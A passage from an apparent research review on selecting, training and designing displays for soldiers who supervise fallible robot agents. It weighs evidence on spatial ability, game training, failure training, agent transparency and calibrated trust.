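Applicants can find the answer by subtracting the drone's heading from the direction of the car park, or by drawing a compass on scrap paper and turning it. They share these methods online, and someone who uses them can get a high score without much spatial ability.

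Selection may explain part of the difference. The Navy had chosen these students partly by their official scores, which were only half as spread out as the laboratory ones. But halving the spread would reduce a correlation of 0.26 to about 0.13, still well above −0.03. Practice is a likely explanation for the rest, although the researchers had no record of who had practised.

The terrain test should be harder to beat because it has no known arithmetical shortcut and the Navy can keep making new maps for it. But an unofficial app offered a practice version within three weeks of the Navy adding the test to its battery in September 2023. Nobody yet knows how well the test will work once candidates have practiced for it.

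Questionnaires are even easier to cheat on. An applicant can raise her score for attentional control without any practice by claiming that noise rarely distracts her. She can also claim to play shooting games every day.

Suppose 100 people apply for 30 jobs operating robots, and the army picks those with the highest questionnaire scores. Fifteen applicants who are average on the real trait exaggerate enough to rank at the top, and the other 15 jobs go to the best of the 85 honest applicants. Those chosen average 0.73 standard deviations above the mean on the real trait, instead of the 1.16 expected if everyone had answered honestly. If the trait correlates at 0.25 with the outcome the army wants to improve, the expected gain in that outcome falls from 0.29 to 0.18 standard deviations. Fifteen honest applicants also lose jobs they would have won.

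An army could avoid much of this by using questionnaires only where people have little to gain from lying. Paullin and colleagues wrote a questionnaire on how well a person's preferences suit drone work. They thought it was best used as a self-assessment to help recruits decide whether the work was for them, in which case a recruit who exaggerated would mainly mislead himself.

### Women and gaming history

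On average, men score higher than women on many spatial tests, and they may be more likely to play the action games that researchers count as relevant experience. Selecting operators by either trait could exclude women who would have been good operators.

A modest difference in average scores can have a large effect on who is selected. If women averaged half a standard deviation lower than men on a test, and the pass mark were set so that 30% of men passed, only about 15% of women would pass. But if the test correlates with performance at 0.25, that score gap implies a performance gap of only an eighth of a standard deviation. If the army could measure performance directly and set a standard that 30% of men met, about 26% of women would meet it.

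The test in this example predicts performance, but it turns away far more women than their performance would justify. A more accurate test would reduce the unfairness, and so would choosing carefully among tests of similar accuracy. Paullin and colleagues proposed two sets of tests for each drone job. One relied as far as possible on tests the Air Force already used, and the other replaced some of these with tests on which men's and women's scores differed less.

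Recruiting gamers is a cruder approach. Chen and colleagues had participants use four ground robots to trap a slow-moving truck. Participants succeeded 63% of the time by hand and 89% with RoboLeader's help. Frequent gamers were significantly better at trapping the truck and had better situation awareness. But 25 of the 28 participants were men, so the experiment gives almost no evidence on whether gaming history would identify good female operators.

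Gaming history is also an indirect measure of whatever makes gamers good at these tasks. If they do well because they read maps and video quickly, an army can test that skill directly. A woman who has never played a shooting game would then have the same chance to show it as a man who plays every night, and the test would reject keen gamers who read maps poorly.

### Selecting for well-calibrated trust

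An army that wanted operators with well-calibrated trust would also need to know which scores to look for. High spatial ability and good attention control are probably helpful, because both should make it easier to check a robot. Propensity to trust has no best score, because trusting soldiers do better with a good robot and worse with a poor one. If an army selected them for one robot, they might become less suitable after a software update changed its reliability. It is unclear whether an army should look for low all-or-none thinking, because studies disagree about how this belief affects trust.

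Nobody appears to have validated any of these tests against calibrated trust in the field. Navy researchers predicted training results, Air Force researchers collected opinions, and ARL researchers mostly counted targets and routes.

Defenders of selection can reply that an army wants successful missions, so a test that predicts success is worth using however it relates to trust. This is a good argument for robots that people steer by hand, as in Lathan and Tracey's maze, but it is less convincing for an agent such as RoboLeader. An operator can find many targets while ignoring good advice, or accept everything from an agent that happened to make no serious mistakes during the test. The advantage of high spatial ability may also shrink as automation takes over more of the work, as Wright and colleagues found in the convoy experiment.

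The army could instead test directly for the behaviour it wants. Applicants would supervise a simulated robot that is sometimes wrong, and the army would score how well they told its right recommendations from its wrong ones. It would not need to know whether high scorers did well because they read maps quickly, switched attention easily or were simply sceptical.

The test would have to be long enough to limit the effect of luck. If the robot made only ten mistakes, an applicant who normally catches 70% of them would catch five or fewer about 15% of the time. The test would also need robots of differing reliability, so that neither trusting nor distrusting applicants had a built-in advantage. Applicants would no doubt practise for this test as well, but if the robot's mistakes kept changing, much of that practice would be in catching them, which is part of the job.

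## Can training make up for the differences?

Practising for a test of catching a robot's mistakes would probably make applicants better at catching them, so an army could give every operator that practice instead of using the test to turn people away. It could also try to improve the underlying trait, for instance by having soldiers with low spatial ability play video games, but this helps only if a higher score on the trait leads to better decisions about the robot. Soldiers can learn when a robot tends to fail without any change in their spatial ability or attention.

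### Ten hours of a shooting game

*Playing an Action Video Game Reduces Gender Differences in Spatial Cognition* (Feng, Spence and Pratt, 2007) tested whether a game could improve spatial skills. The researchers recruited 20 students, 14 women and six men, who had not played video games for four years. They paired students of the same gender with similar test scores, then randomly chose one of each pair to play *Medal of Honor: Pacific Assault*, a first-person shooter. The other played *Ballance*, a puzzle game about steering a ball through a maze. Everyone played for ten hours in the laboratory over up to four weeks.

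The students took two tests before and after training. In the spatial attention test, 24 shapes appeared across a wide area for at most three-hundredths of a second, and students had to say which of eight directions the odd one was in. In the mental rotation test, they had three minutes to pick out pictures of the same object seen from different angles.

The shooter group's average attention score rose from 61% to 74%, while the puzzle group's barely changed (61% to 63%). In a separate experiment with 48 students, regular players of action games had scored 77% and nonplayers 58%, so after ten hours of training the shooter group scored nearly as high as regular players. Mental rotation improved only in the shooter group.

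| Shooter group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial attention, women | 55% | 72% |
| Spatial attention, men | 68% | 78% |
| Mental rotation, women | about 4 items correct | about 7 |
| Mental rotation, men | about 8 items correct | about 10 |

About five months later, Feng and colleagues retested all 20 students. The women in the shooter group had kept their gains in spatial attention. The men had improved slightly more, but two of them had gone on playing action games.

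The women gained more than the men, which suggests that training can narrow a gap between people. If so, an army that selected operators with a spatial test might reject women who could have made up much of the difference with ten hours of training. But because of the pairing, the shooter group contained only seven women and three men. The difference between their gains was significant for attention, F(1,8) = 14.79, but for mental rotation, F(1,8) = 5.19, p was about .05. Both comparisons were also made within the shooter group, so if women improve more than men simply from taking these tests twice, some of their extra gain did not come from the game.

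### The dispute over transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which training improves performance on tasks much like the ones practised, from far transfer, in which it improves performance on quite different tasks. Spotting an enemy in a shooter game is fairly similar to spotting a shape at the edge of a screen, but much less similar to deciding whether to believe a route planner.

Bediou, Adams and colleagues (2017) pooled research from 2000 to 2015 in *Meta-Analysis of Action Video Game Impact on Perceptual, Attentional, and Cognitive Skills*. People trained on action games improved by about a third of a standard deviation more than people trained on other games. Hilgard, Sala and colleagues re-analysed the same studies in *Overestimation of Action-Game Training Effects* and found minimal evidence of transfer. They argued that the apparent benefit might come from publication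 bias, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. They also objected to "salami slicing", in which researchers spread the results from one group of participants over several papers.

Bediou and colleagues tried to meet these objections in a registered report partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research. They grouped results from the same participants, which reduced 29 training studies to 18 separate samples. Young adults who played a shooter for 8 to 50 hours improved by 0.30 standard deviations more than those who played another kind of game (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.50).

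| Skill tested after training | Average gain, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate control of attention | 0.52 | 0.25 to 0.79 |
| Multitasking | 0.41 | −0.29 to 1.11 |
| Spatial cognition | 0.26 | −0.27 to 0.79 |
| Verbal cognition | 0.01 | −0.45 to 0.47 |

Only the gain in deliberate control of attention was significant. This is encouraging for soldiers with low attentional control, but the gains did not differ significantly between skills, so attention may not benefit more than the others. The average gain in spatial cognition is too uncertain to confirm what Feng and colleagues found.

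The registered report did not settle the question of publication bias either. Its tests found no significant bias in the training studies, but with only 18 samples they could have missed it. One correction for bias left the average gain at 0.33. Another turned it into a loss of 0.48, but the interval (−1.81 to 0.85) is too wide for that estimate to mean much. Most of the report's data came from the 2017 meta-analysis, so the two are not independent.

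Researchers who include more kinds of game usually find smaller benefits from training. According to Bediou and colleagues, *Video game training does not enhance cognitive ability* used a broader definition of action games and found a gain from training of 0.10, which was not quite significant (p = .068). Petrova (2026), in *Video games might offer a small boost to memory and mental skills*, describes a new meta-analysis by Rumei Zhao and colleagues of 133 studies and 14,245 people. In the controlled trials, games produced a small overall improvement, and memory was the only specific skill to benefit. Neither the type of game nor the length of training made a significant difference, according to EMJ's *Video Games Linked to Better Cognitive Ability*. These trials included children, older adults and patients, so the results may not apply well to a 20-year-old soldier playing a shooter. But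 they make it harder to assume that more hours would produce a bigger gain.

The evidence is better for exercises that train spatial skill directly. *The malleability of spatial skills* (2013) combined 217 studies and found an average gain of 0.47 standard deviations over control groups, enough to put the average trained person ahead of about 68% of untrained people. Several forms of training worked.

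Training that raises a soldier's score on a spatial or attention test may still do little to improve how the soldier uses a robot's advice. Suppose training raises attention control by 0.52 standard deviations, and attention control correlates at 0.3 with how well people tell a robot's right advice from its wrong advice. The expected improvement in telling them apart is 0.52 × 0.3, or about 0.16 standard deviations. The average trained soldier would then do better than about 56% of untrained soldiers. Even this small gain depends on attention control causing the better decisions, and on training improving attention itself rather than skill at attention tests.

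Gains from training often do not carry over to other tasks. *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions*, a review of nine studies, found that games designed for training usually improved the skills they exercised but often did not improve everyday life or schoolwork.

Action video games might help people learn new tasks faster. In *Action video game play facilitates "learning to learn"*, people trained on action games later learned new perception and memory tasks more quickly than people trained on other games, and a preregistered follow-up also found an effect on learning. A soldier who learned faster might need fewer missions to learn when a robot makes mistakes. To test this, researchers would have to follow people with and without game training as they get to know an imperfect robot.

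### Letting trainees see the machine fail

The more direct approach is to let trainees work with an automated system that makes mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tried this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. The students supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. Students could check the system themselves by clicking on a gauge or graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds.

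The setting is very different from a convoy, but the students, like a robot's supervisor, had to decide whether to keep checking while the aid was silent (reliance) and whether to accept its diagnoses (compliance).

On the first day, the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand. On the second, they learned to use the aid, and the researchers told them all that it could fail and that they should check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half of the students and missed two of the ten for the others. The experimenter told the second group about both misses.

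Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most of them correctly but missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Students who were only warned | Students who also experienced misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not catch the first miss in time | 80% | 18% |
| Did not catch the second miss in time | 22% | 18% |

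Each percentage comes from only nine to eleven people, but the difference at the first miss is too large to attribute easily to chance (p < .01). A warning alone did little, since most of the students who had only been told that the aid could fail did not catch its first failure. Experiencing that failure then helped them about as much as training had helped the others. Learning this way is safe in a simulator, but in a convoy the first thing the aid misses could be an ambush.

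Experiencing misses did not make the students more careful about the aid's diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students accepted the false diagnosis. Those who caught it had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

Bahner and colleagues report the opposite pattern from an earlier experiment of their own. Trainees who had experienced false diagnoses afterwards checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more while the aid was silent. Although the finding about silence came from an exploratory analysis, the two experiments together suggest that people learn about the particular failure they have seen, not that the machine is fallible in general.

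This fits what Lee and See call specificity. Trainees who see RoboLeader miss blocked roads may learn to watch the map when RoboLeader is silent, yet still accept a needless route change. A course would have to include both kinds of error without misleading trainees about how often each occurs. Suppose a robot misses one danger in 100. A trainee who sees ten dangers will usually see no misses, so an instructor has to add some. But two misses in ten would make the robot look 20 times worse than it is, and a trainee who took that rate as typical would trust it too little. The instructor could give the real rate and explain that the exercise includes extra failures.

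Telling people a system's error rate may not be enough if they have no experience with it. The students in Dzindolet's study knew their detector's accuracy, yet its advice seemed to influence them about equally however accurate it was. Explaining its mistakes could also lead to overtrust.

### Looking without noticing

Bahner and colleagues counted the readings that students checked, but a person can look at a reading without taking it in. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports many such cases in a similar simulation with 56 engineering students. When the aid first gave a false diagnosis, 18 students accepted it. Seven had not finished checking, but the other 11 had called up every reading needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong.

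Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading that contradicted the aid, while those who accepted the false diagnosis spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspect that many of the latter still went through the checks they had learned but had stopped paying attention to the results.

Training that only increases checking could therefore lead soldiers to click more without making better decisions. The risk may be greater for people with low attentional control, who already struggle to divide their attention between tasks. An instructor could test for this problem by stopping the exercise and asking what the last reading was, much as Manzey and colleagues did in a second experiment.

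That second experiment, with 88 engineering students, also measured trust. One group rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale while it diagnosed 20 faults correctly in a row. Their trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks. Then the aid gave one false diagnosis, and trust fell slightly below its level before the 20 correct ones. An aid that is right 20 times out of 21 arguably deserves more trust than that, so failure training could replace overtrust with undertrust. Instructors would need to let trainees see the system work well again after a failure, and measure both whether they use its good advice and whether they reject the bad.

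*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent people from following automation when it is wrong. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. The experiments by Bahner and colleagues are consistent with this, since failure training reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it. The researchers also tested the students on the same day as the training, whereas a soldier may not use a robot until months after the course.

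### Does training help low scorers more?

Even if failure training helps the average soldier, it might not reduce the differences between soldiers. To find out, researchers would first measure a trait such as attentional control, before participants know anything about the robot. They would then randomly assign people at every level of the trait to failure training or to an ordinary course of the same length. Afterward, they would have everyone supervise a robot that is sometimes wrong and compare how well each person told its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

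The table gives invented results. Each score is the percentage of right recommendations accepted minus the percentage of wrong ones accepted.

| Attentional control | Ordinary course | Failure training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 50 | 20 points |
| High | 50 | 60 | 10 points |

Here, failure training halves the gap between the groups, from 20 points to 10. If both groups had gained 15 points, the training would be worth giving to everyone but would not narrow the gap. Finding out whether training narrows the gap therefore requires testing the interaction, which is whether the gain depends on the trait.

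The group on the ordinary course is essential because people who do unusually badly on a first test tend to do better on the second even without training, since some of them were just unlucky. If researchers trained only low scorers and measured their improvement, they would mistake this recovery for a benefit of the training. The final test must also be hard enough for high scorers to improve. If high scorers already catch 95% of the robot's mistakes, low scorers will gain more whatever the training is like.

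The experiment would also help explain why people with low attentional control did badly when automation missed things. If they were saving effort because they assumed the aid would alert them, seeing it fail should help them most. If they were already checking as much as they could, failure training should do more for people with high attentional control, who have attention to spare, and the gap between the two groups could widen. Something similar happened in the 2025 experiment on uncrewed vehicles, where a more transparent interface helped only people with higher attentional control.

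Neither Feng and colleagues nor Bahner and colleagues ran this test. Feng and colleagues came closest, finding that women started with lower spatial scores than men and gained more. But they compared people by gender, not initial score, and did not measure the use of a machine's advice. Northwestern University (2012), in a release about the research behind *The malleability of spatial skills*, says spatial training may be especially effective for students with low spatial skills. This is a reason to expect training to narrow differences in spatial ability, though not necessarily in trust.

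Sample size is the main obstacle to finding out whether training helps some soldiers more than others. Suppose failure training improves decisions by 0.7 standard deviations for people in the lower half of a trait and by 0.3 for those in the upper half. An experiment with about 130 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit of 0.5. Detecting the difference between the halves would take nearly 800 people if the analysis split them at the median, or about 500 if it used their exact scores. Few university laboratories can train that many people on a robot simulator. An army that already trains hundreds of operators and has their aptitude scores could run the experiment by randomly assigning them to different versions of the course.

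### Training soldiers and drone teams

Ordinary training on a system does not guarantee that soldiers will use it. Brewer and colleagues found that robotic combat vehicle crews at Fort Carson were slow to adopt the technology despite substantial training. Better training might have helped the crews work out which functions to trust, but the prototypes would still have been unreliable.

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* describes an experiment closer to what an army would need. Thirty teams of three flew a simulated drone. One member of each team secretly worked for the researchers and posed as an autonomous agent. The teams received training in trust calibration, training in coordination or a control course, then flew missions in which the automation and the agent sometimes failed. The experiment can compare the courses overall, but 30 teams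 divided among three courses are too few to show reliably whether a course helps people with one trait more than people with another.

An army could also make up for differences by training everyone to the same standard instead of for the same number of hours. Suppose operators must catch at least 16 of 20 wrong recommendations in a simulator while still accepting most of the right ones. Kelly, who has high attentional control, is ready after three hours, and Lewis, who has low control, after eight. Giving Lewis the extra five hours of instruction may be cheaper than finding another recruit.

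The standard would have to guard against lucky passes. A soldier who normally catches only 70% of the mistakes would still catch 16 or more about 24% of the time, and would be more likely than not to pass at least once in three attempts. Requiring two passes in a row would cut that soldier's chance of passing to about 6% for each pair of tests. The army would also need to repeat the test after software updates, because an operator who had learned one version's mistakes might be unprepared for those of the next.

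## Can the robot's design narrow the differences?

Changing the robot affects everyone who uses it, without having to train each operator separately. ARL's main proposal has been for agents to explain their recommendations, so that an operator can see why RoboLeader recommends leaving the main road. Explanations could narrow the differences between soldiers by reducing the work that some of them find hard. They could also widen the differences, because reading and checking an explanation takes attention that some soldiers can't spare.

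### Aims, reasons and expected results

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what an agent's display should show, in three levels that correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. The first level shows the agent's current state, its aims and the action it proposes. The second shows its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. The third shows the predicted outcome, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

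In a convoy, a first-level message might say that RoboLeader proposes a detour to keep the vehicles safe. A second-level message would add that there may be a bomb on the main road. A third-level message would add that the detour will take ten minutes longer and is 90% likely to be clear. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

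The model draws on Lee and See's view that trust depends on understanding what a machine is for, how it works and how well it performs. Chen and colleagues give the example of an unmanned vehicle that is unreliable in certain terrain but marks threats accurately. An operator who knows this can check the vehicle in that terrain and trust it elsewhere. Her trust is better calibrated, so she makes better decisions about when to use the vehicle, which improves the mission's outcome.

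Any of these steps can fail. An operator may not read the explanation, or may be persuaded by it even when the agent is wrong, as Dzindolet's students seem to have been when they learned why their detector made mistakes. Chen and colleagues also stress that transparency should not always raise trust, since a display that shows an agent is unreliable ought to lower it. Later ARL experimenters nevertheless predicted that explanations would increase trust in the agent, so a result that contradicts their prediction can still support the model.

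### Giving a reason for a detour

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested explanations in two experiments with 60 people each. They recruited students and local people, with an average age of about 21, through the University of Central Florida. Each participant supervised a convoy like the one in the 2013 experiment for three half-hour missions while answering questions from a commander.

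RoboLeader proposed a detour six times in each mission, and four of the six proposals were right. Over three missions, each participant received 12 right recommendations and six wrong ones, the same mix that Adams, Brown and Clark faced. Participants could work out the correct route without RoboLeader, because icons on the map marked possible hazards along the planned route and the commander's messages confirmed which were real and which had cleared.

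In the first experiment, 20 participants received only the recommendation. Another 20 also received a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The last 20 received both, along with the number of hours since RoboLeader had received the report. The percentages below are based on each group's average number of mistakes.

| First experiment | No reason | Reason | Reason and time of report |
|---|---|---|---|
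| Wrong recommendations accepted | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Right recommendations accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Difference | 39 points | 72 points | 50 points |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Participants who were given a reason accepted wrong advice about two-thirds less often (p = .001) and right advice about as often as before. This is the improvement that calibration requires. The difference of 72 points is close to Clark's 75. The reason probably helped because participants then knew which hazard to look for in the commander's messages.

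Adding the time of the report undid much of the benefit (p = .016). Wright and colleagues had not told participants how to use the time, and they think this ambiguity encouraged people to defer to the agent. They also suggest that the extra information overwhelmed participants, but in the workload ratings, people who saw the times reported less time pressure and less frustration than people who saw only the reasons. Some participants may have taken a recent report as proof that the hazard was still there.

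Wright and colleagues counted every wrong acceptance as complacency, although a person could accept wrong advice by misreading the evidence. They also timed decisions, on the theory that a quick decision involves less thought. By this measure, the group given only reasons looks the most complacent when it made mistakes, since its wrong acceptances took 6.1 seconds on average, compared with about 8 seconds in the other groups. But only 11 people in that group accepted any wrong advice, so the times are weak evidence either way.

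The group that made the best decisions reported the least trust. Its ratings were significantly lower than those of the group that saw the times (p = .029), though not than those of the group without reasons. Wright and colleagues had predicted the opposite, but the result fits the transparency model well. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, and people who could see its mistakes had grounds for trusting it less. (The combined scores for usability and trust in this experiment do not equal the sum of their two parts, so the separate trust scores are a safer guide.)

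The experiment also shows that a design can narrow the differences between people without anyone measuring their traits. Of the 20 participants who received no reasons, six accepted all six wrong recommendations and two accepted none. The standard deviation of the number of wrong acceptances was 2.3 in this group and 1.3 in the group that received reasons. It was 2.3 again when the times were added. Part of the narrowing is automatic, because when most people make one mistake or none, there is little room for them to differ. The standard deviation of total correct decisions fell much less, from 2.6 to 2.2.

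### Seeing the hazards on both routes

In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the proposed detour. RoboLeader's explanations now listed every hazard on both routes and how heavily it had weighted each one, such as a high weight for a possible bomb and a low one for fog. The fullest explanation again added the time of each report.

| Second experiment | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and times of reports |
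|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Right recommendations accepted | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Difference | 52 points | 53 points | 49 points |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

None of the differences between these groups was significant. Wright and colleagues conclude that explanations do little to prevent complacency when operators already have complete information about their surroundings.

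Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those in the first experiment, but they also rejected nearly a third of the right ones, compared with less than a tenth before. They got about 74% of their decisions right. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have got 67% right, and participants given a simple reason in the first experiment got 87% right. Seeing hazards on the detour seems to have made participants doubt all of RoboLeader's proposals, including the good ones.

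The two experiments used the same simulator, procedure and source of participants, but they tested different people, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups. Counting only wrong acceptances would make the richer map look like a great success.

### Complacency potential and wrong advice

All 120 participants completed the trait tests before they learned about RoboLeader, so Wright and colleagues could test whether explanations help some people more than others. The most striking result came from the second experiment, in which people with low complacency potential scores rejected more of the wrong recommendations than people with high scores, F(1,54) = 7.51, p = .008.

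The two groups did about equally well when RoboLeader gave no reasons. Low scorers did better than high scorers when it gave reasons (p = .044) and when it gave reasons and times (p = .015). Explanations may widen the gap, perhaps because people who are inclined to check a machine use them and other people ignore them.

The evidence for this is weak. The interaction between complacency potential and explanation was not significant. Only five of the 20 people who received reasons without times were low scorers, so one or two of those five could have produced much of the difference. In the first experiment, high and low scorers did not differ significantly in how much wrong advice they rejected, with or without reasons.

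In the second experiment's analysis of exact scores, people who scored ten points higher on complacency potential made about 2.8 fewer correct decisions out of 18, on average. About 2.3 of these additional errors were correct recommendations that they rejected, and only about 0.5 were wrong ones that they accepted. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.15 between complacency potential and accepting wrong advice, which is too weak to be statistically significant with 60 people.

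High scorers differed from low scorers mainly in refusing good advice, which is odd because complacent people would be expected to accept it. They also rated RoboLeader lower for usability and trust (a correlation of about −0.35, p = .007), although the difference was not significant when Wright and colleagues compared the high and low groups. The researchers suggest that low scorers watched their surroundings more carefully because they trusted the agent less, but low scorers had reported trusting it more.

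One possible explanation is the questionnaire's scoring. Wright and colleagues report that "strongly agree" counted as 1 and "strongly disagree" as 5, except on negatively worded statements. If the other statements favour automation, people who admire machines would get low totals, and "high complacency potential" would mean scepticism. That could explain why high scorers trusted RoboLeader less and rejected more of its good advice.

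The averages give some support to this suspicion. Participants averaged about 37 on a scale from 16 to 80, whereas the cadets and students tested by Pak and colleagues averaged nearly 52. The scoring may still be correct and only its description wrong. But until someone checks, the result is a poor basis for deciding which soldiers need a different display.

### Spatial ability, attention and working memory

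Wright and colleagues also tested working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. Participants judged whether sentences made sense while trying to remember a series of letters. The table shows how each trait was related to participants' use of RoboLeader's advice.

| Trait | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency potential | No significant relation | High scorers made fewer correct decisions (p = .004) |
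| Spatial visualisation (cube test) | High scorers made more correct decisions (p = .015) | No significant relation |
| Spatial orientation | No significant relation | People with better orientation made more correct decisions (p = .041) |
| Perceived attentional control | No significant relation | High scorers made more correct decisions (p = .051) |
| Working memory | No significant relation | High scorers accepted less wrong advice (p = .029) |

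No trait predicted the use of advice in both experiments. Wright and colleagues expected traits to matter more in the second one, where participants had more information to combine, and four of the five results fit that expectation. Their explanation is reasonable, but with five traits and several outcomes tested, some of the results could also have arisen by chance. The working-memory result, for instance, appeared when they analyzed exact scores but not when they compared high and low groups.

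These results are still among the most relevant on ability and trust calibration, because participants had to decide whether a specific recommendation was right. People with better spatial skills or attention sometimes judged this more accurately.

The cube test predicted performance more consistently on a task that did not involve RoboLeader's advice. High scorers found more targets in both experiments, with correlations of about 0.27 and 0.38. In the second experiment, spatial orientation was strongly related to how well participants understood events along their route, F(1,54) = 16.98, p < .001. This result would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

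In the first experiment, people who rated their attentional control more highly also reported slightly more trust in RoboLeader (a correlation of about 0.28, p = .031). The earlier experiments that found no link were too small to rule out one of that size. The link did not reappear in the second experiment, and it may partly reflect a habit of giving favourable answers on questionnaires.

Explanations may help people with higher ability more than others. In the first experiment, high scorers on the cube test made better decisions than low scorers when RoboLeader gave only its reasons, but the two groups performed similarly in the other conditions. In the second, understanding differed significantly by spatial orientation ability only when RoboLeader gave reasons. The 2025 experiment on uncrewed vehicles is consistent with this.

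Fuller explanations may, however, narrow differences related to working memory. People with low working memory understood events less well than people with high working memory, but the gap was smallest with the fullest explanations.

In each of two experiments, Wright and colleagues ran about 20 tests of whether the effect of a trait depended on the explanation. None was significant. If explanations never changed the effect of a trait, about two of the 40 tests should have been significant by chance, so the hints deserve little weight. The experiments were also far too small to rule out a moderate effect. They support giving operators a short, relevant reason, but they don't show whether doing so brings low scorers closer to high scorers.

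### Two smaller experiments on explanation and dialogue

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studied a robot that travels with soldiers on foot. The participants were 45 college students, 15 for each of three displays. They watched a map of the robot's journey and answered questions about it, but made no decisions. The simplest display showed the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second added areas that could help or harm the robot, such as rough ground or places at risk of shelling. The third added a forecast of the robot's condition and showed which areas were uncertain.

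Trust rose slightly among students with the second display, from 57.2 to 60.7 on a scale from 11 to 77, and fell slightly among those with the other two. The difference between these changes was just significant (p = .045), but a second questionnaire, designed to measure trust in robots, showed no such effect (p = .677). The students did not see how often the robot's judgements were right, so the rise could have made their trust better calibrated or moved it towards overtrust.

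When Boyce and colleagues asked which part of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 students with the fullest version named the icons for the robot's current condition. None named the forecasts or the marks of uncertainty, which belong to the third level of the transparency model. So a display can provide all three levels while its users take in only the first, and the results of experiments that compare displays depend partly on what people choose to read.

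The summary of this experiment mentions no significant effects of individual differences. That statement is based only on a test of whether the three groups had similar scores for mental rotation, working memory, gaming and attentional control. Similar scores make the comparison of displays fairer, but they don't show whether traits affected trust, for example whether students with high attentional control trusted the robot more than those with low attentional control.

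Boyce and colleagues also repeated their trust analysis, adjusting for each trait. The evidence that the displays changed trust became somewhat stronger after adjusting for gaming (p = .018), mental rotation (p = .032) or attentional control (p = .036). The traits may therefore have accounted for a little of the variation in trust, but this analysis does not show that any display reduced their influence.

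*Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) tested the link between traits and trust more directly. While a simulated robot searched a building, 32 participants kept watch outside, identified people and vehicles that entered the area, and told the robot whether it had understood what it saw. The exchange ended with the participant's answer for 15 of them, while the robot replied to the other 17 and could disagree.

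Participants rated their trust in the robot after each of two missions. These ratings were not significantly related to attentional control, working memory, or scores on a test of implicit trust, which infers attitudes without asking about them. But Wright and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for the groups of 15 and 17. In groups that small, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant at the usual threshold, so the result rules out only a very strong link.

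How the robot communicated did not affect trust either, but it did affect how much attention participants had left. When they were busy, those whose robot replied took an average of six seconds to identify an armed person, compared with four seconds in the other group. Among participants whose robot replied, those with lower attentional control also tended to report a higher workload (r = −0.45, p = .072).

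That last result comes from 17 people and does not meet the usual standard, but it illustrates a real risk. A robot that explains and discusses its conclusions gives its supervisor another task, which may be hardest on the people the explanations should help. A short reason beside the recommendation seems safer than a conversation, at least when the operator has other threats to watch for.

### Fitting the robot to the operator

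If one display cannot suit everybody, an army could tailor the display to each soldier. This would use some of the same tests as selecting soldiers for the job, but they would have less reason to exaggerate, since a soldier who already has the job gains nothing by giving false answers.

Army Research Laboratory researchers explored this idea with automated driving in *Analysis of Facial Expressions* (Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues, 2020). They used a statistical model to sort people into four groups, according to the laboratory's *Personality-based approach may be key to partnering with robots* (2020). The model combined lasting traits, such as personality and ways of coping with uncertainty, with temporary states, such as stress, perceived workload and initial trust. They then compared the groups' reported trust and facial expressions as the level and reliability of the automation changed.

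One group was prone to overtrust. Its members' facial expressions changed a lot during the drive, and Neubauer suggests that they need help forming realistic expectations and taking over from the automation when appropriate. Another group was biased against automation from the start and showed little expression. Neubauer warns that the same kind of help might make matters worse for this group. For example, a reminder to "check this carefully" could correct overtrust in the first group but confirm the second group's belief that the machine is useless.

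Judging a design only by its average effect can be misleading. If a design helps half of its users and harms the other half equally, the average effect will be zero, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the design does nothing.

The grouping is less useful as evidence that traits cause overtrust. Initial trust and workload helped define the groups, so some differences in later trust are unsurprising, and it is unclear how much personality contributed. Facial expressions also have a drawback as a guide for the robot, because a camera would reveal least about people who show little expression, including the group biased against automation.

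Researchers have also grouped people by how their trust in automation changes. One group, the "disbelievers", hardly trusts it at all. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* addresses how to predict someone's group before they have used the machine. If a robot could identify a disbeliever on the first day, it might begin with easy tasks in which the soldier could see it succeed.

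The table uses invented cases to show how accurate a test for overtrust would have to be to help an army decide whom to warn. In each case, a warning improves decisions by 10 percentage points for people who overtrust a robot and worsens them by 10 points for everyone else. The table gives the average gain from warning everyone and from warning only the people the test identifies. These figures assume that the test is equally accurate for both groups.

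| Share of soldiers who overtrust | Warn everyone | Test is right 70% of the time | Test is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
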